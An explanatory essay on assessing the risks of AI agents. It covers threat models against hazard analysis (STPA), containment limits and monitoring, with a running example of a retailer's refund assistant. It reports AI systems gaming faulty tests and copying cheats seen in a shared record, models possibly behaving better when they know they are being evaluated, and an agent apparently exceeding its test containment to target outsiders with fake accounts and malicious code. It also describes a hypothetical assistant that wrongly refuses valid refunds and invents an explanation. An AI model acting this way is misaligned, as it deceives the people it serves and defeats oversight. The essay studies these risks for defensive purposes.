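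Nobody has settled how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October, before the release of Mythos 5.2, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5. The possible explanations were better training and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's own audits found a rise in evaluation awareness, so the second explanation may apply to Mythos 5.2 too. A rating of "low" is therefore a judgement about several uncertain claims, and an organisation that deploys one of these models should not record the rating in a risk register as a measured likelihood.

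### One agent and 256

Even an accurate test of one agent may not predict what a group will do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that could not be solved honestly, because one of the tests supplied with each problem required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated by breaking these rules to pass the faulty test.

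In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

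Part of this gap could exist because some problems are easier to cheat on. An agent and its neighbours would all cheat more on those problems, whether or not they influenced each other. Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of influence, because they changed only what agents saw in a shared record of their teammates' work. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these experiments.

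| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% looks odd beside the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in another experiment to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents working without it.

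Rejecting bad work gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

The results do not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Still, an assessor cannot apply the rate for a single agent to a team. If the retailer ran several assistants that consulted a shared file of past decisions, one wrongly approved refund could become a precedent for the others. Its testers would need to plant such a refund in the file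 and see what the assistants did next.

### Starting from hazards

All these problems arise because assessors start by asking who might attack. In 2023, Khlaaf proposed that they start with hazards when the concern is harm from a system, since threat modelling covers harm to the system. Khlaaf regards a threat as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. Stated conditions of use help limit the hazards assessors must consider.

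Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it needs a separate safety requirement to stop it from doing so when another driver would have to brake or swerve sharply. Similarly, an assistant could follow the retailer's policy and still harm customers.

AISI's incident fits this argument well, because the test system endangered things outside it. But Khlaaf wrote when most language models only produced text, and agents blur the distinction between safety and security. An agent that evades its operator's controls to target a stranger is a security problem for the operator and a safety problem for the stranger. A threat model can cover part of this if the team lists the agent as a possible insider.

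Khlaaf recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for harms that arise from interactions between parts of a system. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the principle that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
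3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.
4. Find the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe case, and set constraints to prevent them.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely failures are. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors broke catastrophic failures down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues consider this method a poor fit for AI because it assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance, while language models work in open-ended settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers.

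Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method, and Jackson and colleagues summarise their version. Assessors look for hazards under four headings: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it has the means to do) and the areas of life it could affect. Under each heading, they consider what could go wrong through the system's competence and through its incompetence. They then trace pathways between the system's features and possible harms, working both forwards and backwards. They place each risk in a band, record their assumptions and uncertainty, and combine the results in a report card. Unlike the Bayesian risk models described earlier, this approach does not require a probability for every combination of factors. Jackson and colleagues call it robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, and they do not report how many hazards it finds.

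### A refusal with no attacker

The retailer can apply STPA to a loss that its threat model omits, in which customers do not get money they are owed. The hazard is that the assistant closes a valid claim without paying it. In the control structure, the assistant issues the refund command, and the order record provides feedback on whether the goods have come back.

| How the refund command can be unsafe | Example |
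|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | The assistant refuses a customer who has returned the goods |
| Given when it should not be | It pays for goods that the customer has kept |
| Given at the wrong time | It pays before the warehouse has inspected the parcel |
| Stopped too soon | It pays for only one of two returned items |

After the frauds, the retailer tells the assistant to refuse any refund unless the order record shows a return. But the warehouse enters returns only on Fridays. When a customer whose returned parcel reached the warehouse on Monday asks for a refund on Tuesday, the assistant refuses. It tells the customer that the warehouse has looked for the parcel and does not have it. The assistant has no tool for asking the warehouse, so this explanation is invented, but the customer has no reason to doubt it.

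Suppose this happens to 60 customers a month, and 18 of them give up on refunds averaging 60 euros each. Customers would lose 12,960 euros a year (18 × 60 × 12), more than four times the retailer's latest estimate of its own losses from fraud. The retailer might never notice, because the unpaid refunds would look like savings in its accounts.

Wisakanto and colleagues' headings help explain why the harm is so large. The assistant lacks knowledge of the warehouse's timetable but has the capability to write a convincing explanation. A less capable model might have sent a reply so confused that the customer wrote again.

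The remedy is mostly ordinary code. A program can keep each claim open until the next Friday's returns are in, then check the record again. Until then, the reply should state only that the return is not yet on record. The head of customer support can also count each week's refused claims for which a parcel later turned up. The retailer can then measure how often the hazard occurs without deciding whether the invented search was a mistake or a deception.

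### Do strict limits make the motive irrelevant?

Many security engineers would reply that an organisation does not need a new method for uninstructed agents, because an agent cannot damage what it cannot reach, whether it is following a fraudster, misunderstanding its task or pursuing a goal of its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says that an agent with more access can do more harm, whether it acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions. After the July incident, AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

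The incident largely supports this reply. With a short list of permitted internet addresses, the agents could have downloaded their tools but not sent files to strangers, and nobody would have had to work out Mythos 5's goals. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations. The list would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block posts, because programmers download many tools from the site and the agent submitted its code there.

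Limits on an AI system can fail without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's four cases, the evaluation was supposed to have no internet connection. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. When a limit fails, the model's tendencies determine how much harm follows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents both to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

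Access limits also do not prevent the refused refunds. To refuse a refund, the assistant needs only the order record and the ability to reply, both of which its job requires. The retailer's fraud control helped cause the harm, and further restrictions on refunds would make it worse.

The hazard-based approach also has weaknesses. AISI's staff knew that the agents had internet access but did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. STPA would have prompted the staff to ask when internet access might be unsafe, but they would still have had to think of fake identities and malicious code themselves, or at least of harm to outsiders. There is also no good evidence that teams using STPA find more of an AI agent's hazards than teams using a threat model that lists the agent as an insider.

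For the retailer, limits enforced by code are best for things the assistant should never do, such as paying a fourth refund to the same customer in a month, because they work without predicting its behaviour. Hazard analysis is more useful for harm the assistant can do within its permissions. Even with both, the retailer still needs to monitor the assistant in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control cannot centre on testing before release, and favours staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If the retailer later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, it could start with 50 orders a week and have someone check every change before the parcels leave.
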